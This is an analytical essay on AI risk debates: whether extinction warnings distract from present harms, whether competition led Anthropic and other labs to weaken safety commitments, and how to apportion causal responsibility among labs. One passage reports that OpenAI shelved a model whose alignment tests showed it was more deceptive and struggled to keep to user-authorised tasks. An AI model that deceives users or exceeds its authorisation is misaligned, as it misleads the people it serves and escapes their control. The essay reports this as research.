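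The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on readers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure, and by 2024 many people in the group that read nothing had probably seen plenty of headlines about extinction. Participants could also give every risk a 10, so the ratings don't show how people divide limited attention, as an editor must when choosing stories for the front page.

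*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction came last. Social Change Lab, a British research group, found a similar result in a randomised trial it ran with 3,467 adults in March 2026, reported in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

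These results make it hard to believe that extinction captivates the public at the expense of jobs. But they do not refute the critics, because neither group reported whether reading about extinction made people care less about anything else. They could even support a different version of the claim. If extinction rarely moves people to act, a company that fears regulation might prefer newspapers to write about extinction instead of jobs.

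Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They believe the danger of extinction is real but recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead. The results favour a strategy that their earlier polling had already suggested. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one can greatly affect the theme's score. The mental health theme scored low because of a single unpopular message about an AI therapist.

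### What the critics say about institutions

The critics can reply that they were talking about institutions, not readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention. Critics were already raising institutional concerns in 2023. *Nature*'s editors wrote about regulation that June, and in October Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned about the flow of resources and the attention of legislators.

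Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the institutional argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument, as they reconstruct it, is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems, and that these effects distract from present harms. They found little evidence for most of these steps. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They allow that there could be some trade-offs, such as a regulator having to choose between cleaning biased training data and preparing for a catastrophe.

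They also point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023. Google searches for algorithmic bias increased, and in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so these figures cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the August grant may have been decided before the warnings. In a statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had no clear effect on searches for most other topics, but were associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful.

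The people who gathered this evidence had a stake in the answer. The analyst who collected the search and grant data worked in AI governance and leaned towards the camp that worries about extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had made the distraction argument and later said he was wrong. He thinks the institutional version of the argument has failed too, because people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's policy work.

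No study has yet measured how the warnings affected newsrooms, legislatures or grant budgets, but a few describe what these institutions pay attention to. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that reported harms or risks of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal risks and rights, and only 7.2% covered existential risks. Extinction did not dominate the news over the whole period, but editors could still have dropped other stories for it during a few months in 2023. The sample also lacks about three quarters of the articles the researchers selected, because of paywalls and dead links, and the model put roughly one in seven of the risks in a test sample into a plainly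 wrong category.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study of legislatures. It examines the reports of 18 committees that American states set up to study AI. Of these reports, 61% discussed discrimination or toxic content and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals, so talk of extinction can hardly have displaced other topics. The reports still said little about risks, and economic motives may explain why. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted AI to help their state's economy, and the reports gave more space to benefits than to risks. Critics who blame weak regulation on talk of extinction have to rule out this simpler explanation.

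The evidence from Europe gives the critics more support. Kayser-Bril notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. A few months later, by the same account, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events fit the critics' claim, but a government's worry about falling behind American companies could also explain them. Kayser-Bril adds that official documents, such as American ones from 2016, did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but a White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, did mention the possibility of extinction. It advised, however, that such long-term worries should have little influence on policy.

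Events in California in 2024 point the other way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the vetoed bill, which is evidence against the idea that laws inspired by fear of catastrophe suit AI companies. The critics could answer that companies like the fear and dislike only the laws. They would then need to show that companies gain enough from the fear to justify the risk of such laws.

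The evidence that talk of extinction draws research away from present harms is weaker still. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. This shows that the two fields are separate, but it doesn't show that one grew at the other's expense. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists how funding influences this division as a question for future research.

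### A test in Parliament

The claim about legislators can be tested, because parliaments publish what their members say and ask. In Britain, a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI has used arguments about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. A group like this could recruit 600 members of the two Houses willing to hear about extinction risk, brief 300 chosen at random, and brief the other 300 a year later.

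Researchers would count the questions, speeches and amendments in which each member raised present harms during that year. They would list the harms in advance (discrimination, sexual deepfakes, job losses and surveillance, for example) and do the counting without knowing who had received the briefing. They would then compare the two groups' counts, using the previous year to check that both had started at a similar level.

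Suppose both groups had averaged four contributions the year before, and that the briefed members then averaged five and the waiting members six. Interest in present harms would have risen in both groups, but the briefing would have reduced contributions by about one per member, which would support the critics. Equal averages would be evidence against their claim. With 300 members in each group and a standard deviation of six contributions, the margin of error for the difference between the averages would be just under one contribution either way. Equal averages would therefore rule out a loss of one contribution per member, but not a smaller loss. Fixing the period at a year also prevents either side from changing the time scale after seeing the result. Elster complained that functional explanations allow such changes.

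This test would not detect distraction among the ministers and party managers who decide what Parliament debates. Members who had heard the briefing might also share its message with those still waiting for it, making the effect look smaller than it was.

The same records could help to test the benefit claim. If the briefed members called for more binding duties on AI companies than the waiting members did, the warnings would be creating a risk for those companies, at least during that year. The effect may depend on who gives the warning, however, because a campaigner who warns of extinction usually asks for laws, while a company executive who does so may ask for voluntary rules. Testing Kayser-Bril's version would therefore require a third group of members who hear about extinction from an AI company.

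## Does competition weaken AI firms' safety commitments?

Many of the people who run the AI industry and many of its critics, including Amodei and the employees who signed the July petition, believe that competition makes developers less careful. If they are right, having fewer or more careful rivals would lead firms to make stronger safety commitments or keep more of those they have made. A mathematical model can show how competition could weaken these commitments, but finding out whether it did requires evidence about particular firms.

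### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

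If the winning team has chosen safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss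 when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

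Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ, because capability then matters more to the result and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability, because the weaker teams then take the risks and seldom win in a larger field. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

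Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability. If every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes almost no precautions. This result concerns knowledge of capability, so outside evaluators may still help labs stay cautious by showing each what precautions the others take. Publishing the labs' capabilities as well could make the race more dangerous, even if reporting precautions makes it safer.

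The model shows that competition can reduce safety even though a disaster would harm every team, but like Schelling's model of segregation, it shows only that the mechanism is possible. The result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that precautions slow a team down. Competition also does not always reduce safety in the model. Two teams with an enmity (e) of 0.5 choose complete safety if they know nothing about either team's capability. To apply the model to AI companies, even someone who accepts all its assumptions would have to estimate how hostile the companies are to one another and how much time they save by being careless.

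### Why AI companies may bear too little of the cost

The model has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators, so Askell and colleagues considered what happens when these are present. They noted that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, which gives them a reason to hurry even if nobody wins outright. They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm unsafe products cause.

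AI companies pay for only part of the harm their systems cause. Many of the people an AI system harms never bought it, such as defendants kept in jail because of a biased risk score. Regulators find the systems hard to assess, and a company can move to a country with weaker rules. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, and the company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for.

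Companies have a collective action problem when they would all prefer that everyone took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies can solve it while still competing on their products. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects their plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a federal regulator can monitor the nuclear body and impose real penalties. AI companies' voluntary safety policies mostly lack such backing.

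In the same analysis, a company with no rivals would still spend too little on protecting outsiders, because it would not bear the full cost of harming them. A weak safety commitment is therefore not by itself evidence of competitive pressure. Anyone who blames competition has to show that the company would have promised more, or kept its promise for longer, if its rivals had behaved differently.

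### How to test a cause within one case

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case by comparing the evidence with what we would expect to find if each rival explanation were true. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. A straw-in-the-wind test barely changes our confidence either way. An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay credible, but passing adds little support. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. Passing a doubly decisive test strongly supports one explanation and all but eliminates the others.

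Likelihood ratios quantify these differences. The ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. Multiplying the explanation's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a company drops a safety promise, and we start with even odds on whether competition was the cause or only an excuse. The company then publicly blames its rivals. If the probability of such a statement is 0.9 when competition was the cause and 0.6 when it was an excuse, the odds that competition was the cause rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Suppose instead that we find an internal memo in which managers worry about losing ground to a rival. We would seldom see such a memo, so its probability might be only 0.3 if competition was the cause. But managers who only wanted an excuse would have little reason to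 write it for one another, so its probability might be 0.03 if competition was an excuse. The odds that competition was the cause would then be 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

The table gives an example of each test, starting from even odds. The public statement is the hoop test, and the memo is the smoking-gun test.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if competition was the cause | Probability if it was not | Confidence if we find it | Confidence if we look and don't find it |
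|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

We can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if each adds something new. If a company issues three statements on the same day, all giving the same reason, they count for little more than one.

Rival explanations may also both be true. An executive might fear competitors and welcome them as an excuse. The calculation therefore needs a claim that is either true or false, such as "Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause if it had expected its rivals to keep equivalent promises." Collier's original article neglected the problem of compatible explanations, but his 2019 addendum recommends Sherry Zaks's work on it.

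The probabilities are judgements, and two careful people may choose different ones. In Bennett's *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), the political scientist Macartan Humphreys defends the method on the grounds that it exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway. A reader who rejects the conclusion can point to the number that seems wrong.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. It set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and said Anthropic would pause if those safeguards were not ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

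Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed theft of a model is now among the recommendations.

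Anthropic must also now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs. If this is a major reason for the decision, both the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

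Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic's old promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any rival that was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the 2026 change reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

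Anthropic's public explanation passes the hoop test, which raises a starting probability of 50% to about 60%. The history of the exception adds some support. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, quotes 2023 advice from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR suggested that developers reserve the right to continue if others were racing ahead and efforts to stop them had failed. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the worry about reckless rivals in 2026 to justify a decision it had already made.

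But the exception complicates the competition explanation. If a rival had passed a threshold without safeguards, the old rules already allowed Anthropic to weaken its own. Competition explains why the company wanted a way out, but not why it rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. Karnofsky considered using the exception and rejected the idea. He expected that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought staff would be confused by having one plan to follow and another on paper.

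Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". This rules out the claim that competition had already forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind in February 2026. Anthropic may still have dropped the promise because it expected to face that choice. In the race model, too, teams cut their precautions because of what they expect their rivals to do. The difference between facing the choice and expecting it matters for assigning blame, because no rival had yet done what Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

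Karnofsky's account comes closest to direct proof that competition weakened a safety commitment. He expected the safeguards for the next levels of capability to require a pause, possibly of several years, and thought pausing would be a bad idea for Anthropic. He added that "perhaps it would be" a good idea if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, which he considered implausible. This is almost exactly the counterfactual in question, and it comes from the person who knew the decision best. It is weaker evidence than an internal memo because he hedged it and published it on the day of the change, when he was defending his own work.

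He also denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some firms not far behind would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. This makes competition more important. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would at least prefer that everyone paused, so an enforceable agreement would appeal to them. Firms that want to overtake the leader would have to be forced to pause.

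### The promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay development until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay development.

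These promises are what one would expect from a company worried about rivals. A company that wanted only to avoid losing revenue would have no reason to promise a delay for when it is ahead, since a delay costs money whether or not anyone is behind. The promise to delay also closely matches a result of the race model, in which a leader whose rivals know its capability is as careful as its lead allows.

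The value of this evidence depends on whether the promises will ever apply. Anthropic has to be confident about what other companies can do and are about to do, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence for this. The promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one leading company is careless. A sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic has promised to pause in circumstances it does not expect.

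Later versions kept this structure. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and said that this had also been true in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. It also keeps the sentence saying that the feared situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic's six-week delay later in the year shows that it can wait without a rule requiring it to, but not that it would wait as long as the old rules might have required.

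### Three other explanations

Karnofsky said the revision was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws in the old rules, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. One flaw was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

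The promise also created a bad incentive, because Anthropic might have had to stop work if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable, or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund accept that the incentive was a real problem.

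Danger would be hard to measure even if Anthropic had no rivals. But some of what Karnofsky calls unachievable was unachievable only in the time available. Security researchers at RAND, an American think tank, consider protection against the most capable state attackers currently impossible and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have waited for that help if it had been willing to stop, but it was unwilling partly because its rivals would not stop. Competition therefore helps explain why some of the rules were unworkable.

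The second alternative explanation is commercial interest, since a pause would cost Anthropic sales even if it had no competitors. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that the discussion ignored the money that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain when the company sold its shares. One also recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Karnofsky acknowledged that the policy had given this impression and that Anthropic was responsible. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

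Promises that would take money or effort but wouldn't let a rival get ahead can help distinguish commercial interest from competition. A company that feared only its rivals should be willing to make them. Williams and Freund list several that Anthropic could have made and did not, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic also dropped a duty to explain in writing, at an earlier threshold for automated research, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, although writing such a document takes far less time than a pause. On the other hand, its new risk reports cover models it uses only internally, and no other leading developer reported on such models in a structured way. The evidence is therefore mixed, and ordinary reluctance to be bound could explain some of it.

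The third explanation is the political climate. Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had not led to the joint action it had hoped for because governments had come to care more about economic competitiveness than about safety. This explains the timing poorly, since Karnofsky said that weak prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. It is also more a part of the competition explanation than an alternative to it. Strong regulation would have stopped less careful firms from overtaking Anthropic, and without it the company had to consider what those firms would do. One commenter objected that Anthropic had helped to create the climate it complained of, because Amodei had earlier treated a pause in his writing as not worth considering.

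Williams and Freund reasoned that if competition is the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, they thought its efforts fell short. In September, Amodei called for common limits on the pace of development. This suggests that Anthropic does feel trapped by competition, since a company using its rivals as an excuse would be less likely to ask the government to remove that excuse. But Karpf's argument that the proposals would benefit Anthropic weakens this evidence, as does the fact that asking for a rule is much easier than obeying one.

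### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. By contrast, OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to building human-level AI first.

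Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Other companies' actions could also affect Meta's commitments, because Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A danger that other companies' models had already created might therefore not count.

Four leading companies have made some of their precautions depend on what others do. This is good evidence that they consider competition when writing their policies. It is weaker evidence that each felt the same pressure independently, because METR had published suggested wording for such a clause in 2023, and many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Having such a clause also does not prove that a company has lowered a safeguard. Insiders' accounts of OpenAI shortening its safety tests come closer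 to proving this.

The clauses could also make competition more damaging. Suppose each of four firms will relax a safeguard if any rival goes without it. After one careless release without the safeguard, the other three would relax it too, and each could truthfully say that it was responding to a rival. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect, as long as OpenAI can tell how protective the rival is. Williams and Freund worry that other companies could similarly cite Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reports.

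### Companies that held back

Competition does not always defeat caution, as several companies have given up speed or performance for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

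This counts against the idea that competition makes it impossible for any company to wait. It is weaker evidence about precautions that would benefit only outsiders, because customers themselves don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap in its schedule was short. A company that shelved a model its customers would have liked, and lost them to a rival as a result, would be a much stronger counterexample.

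The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement as a precaution. Six weeks after its release, the model was still competitive and led an independent ranking of models whose weights anyone can download.

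In an older example, Anthropic introduced protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, while competition was intense, and later reported that they had not cost it an unreasonable amount. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the scaling policy. Rivalry may even have helped such policies spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and 11 companies besides Anthropic had one by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", though the companies may have been responding to governments or public concern as much as to each other.

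In most of these cases the precaution was cheap, brief or useful to customers. The promise that Anthropic abandoned could have required it to stop for years while others continued. Competition may therefore have little effect on many safeguards but a large effect on promises that could require a long delay. In the race model, too, a team has no reason to skimp on a precaution that doesn't slow it down.

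### How far the evidence supports the claim

The table gives numbers for the evidence on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if it had expected its rivals to keep equivalent ones. The figures are illustrative judgements, except those for the public statement, which are the same as above.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
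| Anthropic publicly blames a collective action problem | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Exceptions for reckless rivals date from 2023 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The new policy promises a delay when Anthropic is in the lead | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| The person who led the change puts design flaws first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

Starting from even odds, these ratios give a probability of about 76%. A sceptic may think that a company looking for excuses would have prepared an exception in 2023 anyway, and that a promise to delay when in the lead requires no sacrifice. Setting the ratios for these two pieces of evidence to 1 lowers the probability to 52%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic's conditional promises are sincere, and its past statements are not enough evidence to resolve it.

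Competition was probably one reason Anthropic stopped promising to pause, and it may well have been decisive. There is less evidence that competition has weakened the safeguards already in use. Williams and Freund found that the new policy lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections, and they had doubted that the company would ever have paused. If they were right about that, the promise would not have prevented much harm, although dropping it spared Anthropic some of the embarrassment of breaking it. For the industry as a whole, the best evidence of lower standards in practice is still the reports about OpenAI's tests.

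Better evidence may come from the lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement. If the case proceeds, the subscribers' lawyers could obtain internal messages about why the four companies hurried or waited. Anthropic could also provide a test by gaining a clear lead with a highly capable model. If it then delayed until it could show that the model was safe, competition would be the better explanation for its earlier retreat. If it proceeded without showing this and with no rival close behind, it would have broken the promise in its appendix, and commercial interest would explain more of the retreat.

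## Measuring each actor's causal share

Suppose competition did lead several labs to take fewer precautions, and a harm followed. Under the but-for test used in law, a particular lab caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without that lab. This test fails when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that more causes were present than were needed to produce it, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it.

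Suppose that during an election campaign, people use models from labs A, B and C to make fake videos. They make 4,000 a day with A's model, 2,000 with B's and 1,000 with C's. Fact-checkers can cope with fewer than 5,000 a day, but at 5,000 or more they fall behind and false stories spread.

The total is 7, so the harm occurs. Without A it would be 3, and the fact-checkers would cope. Without B it would be 5, and without C it would be 6, so the fact-checkers would still fall behind in either case. According to the but-for test, A is therefore the only cause. But A's 4 units would have done no harm alone, so B and C must have contributed. The result is even stranger if two labs add 5 units each, because neither passes the test, which implies that nobody caused the harm.

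### Two tests that allow for extra causes

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act was a cause if some set of things that actually happened was enough for the harm with the act but not without it. A's and B's 6 units were enough, and A's 4 alone were not, so B was a cause. C was also a cause, because A's and C's 5 units were enough too. Wright calls this weak necessity, according to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), because the act has to be necessary only within one such set. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the act was necessary given everything else that happened.

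The NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argued that Wright never defined it properly. In one of Wright's examples, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, so the test appears to count Claire as a cause. Wright answered that sufficiency also requires Pamela to be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objected that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, since anyone who drinks the tea dies either from the poison or from something quicker.

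Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, avoid the difficulty by starting from an explicit causal model. The model lists the relevant variables, the values each can take, and equations for how they affect one another. On their account, an act is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would depend on the act under some change to the other variables, and that change does not bring in a causal path that was not really at work.
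3. Every part of the supposed cause is needed.

Lab B meets the second condition because the harm would depend on B if C had added nothing. A and B would then produce 6 units together, while A alone would produce only 4.

The restriction on changes matters when one cause produces an effect before another can. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Similarly, a criminal might write malware with lab A's model when lab B's would have worked equally well. The Halpern-Pearl account counts A's release, but not B's, as a cause of the attack only if the causal model records which lab's model the criminal used. If it records only that both were available, both releases count as causes. So when ten companies release models that all lack the same safeguard, all ten may make attacks hard to prevent,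 even though only one of them contributes to any given attack.

### Three measures of a share

These tests give only a yes or a no. At least three measures go further and put a number on each actor's part.

The simplest measure of an actor's causal share is its proportion of the total input. A added 4 of the 7 units, so its share is 57%. B's share is 29% and C's is 14%.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an actor's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the actor decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Lab A is also already decisive, so its degree is 1. B and C would each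 become decisive if the other dropped out, so each has a degree of 1/2.

The third measure, the Shapley value, began as a fair way to divide a surplus that several producers had created together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains. To apply it here, we suppose that the labs start up one at a time in a random order, and we attribute the whole harm to the lab that brings the total to 5 or more. There are six possible orders. In the two where A starts first, the second lab, either B or C, brings the total to that level. In the other four, A does. Averaging over all six orders gives A a share of 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each.

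| Measure | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of input | 57% | 29% | 14% | How much of the hazard did this lab produce? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close was the harm to depending on this lab? |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How much of the harm falls to this lab if we divide all of it by how often each lab tips the balance? |

B produces twice as many videos as C, but only the first measure reflects this. The other two treat B and C alike because either is enough to take A over the threshold. The proportion suits cases where harm rises steadily with the total, as it would if each fake video misled a few more voters. It is less suitable when no harm occurs until the total reaches a certain level.

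Degrees of responsibility add up to 2 here and to 6 in the close election, rather than to 1, so they can't be used as each actor's share of damages. Halpern calls the definition "naive" and suggests alternatives, such as halving the degree with each further change needed. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* cautions that the exact figures may mean little, although they can still be used to rank causes.

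Shapley values add up to the whole, and Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, showed that they are the only way to divide a group's blame that satisfies a certain set of desirable properties. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions the drawback that people who contribute more to a shared task may receive more of the blame when it fails. This objection is serious for a team in which one member does most of the work, but weaker for rival labs, because what they contribute here is the hazard itself.

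None of the three measures shows what would happen if one lab stopped. C has a positive share on all of them, yet closing C alone would leave 6 units and the same harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a similar warning about credit. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each could claim credit for five lives, the fifth person would seem justified in staying to help instead of saving somebody else, and that conclusion is clearly wrong. A regulator who can close only one lab should therefore use the but-for test, which picks out A. Someone dividing a compensation bill needs shares that add up to the whole, such as the percentages juries assign or the market shares judges use to divide liability.

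### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Labs can also use overdetermination as a defence. A lab may admit that its model will cause harm but argue that stopping would achieve nothing, because a rival would build the same thing. Safety policies that judge a model's risk relative to rivals' models rely on similar reasoning. The argument needs several premises, and a lab may have evidence for only some of them.

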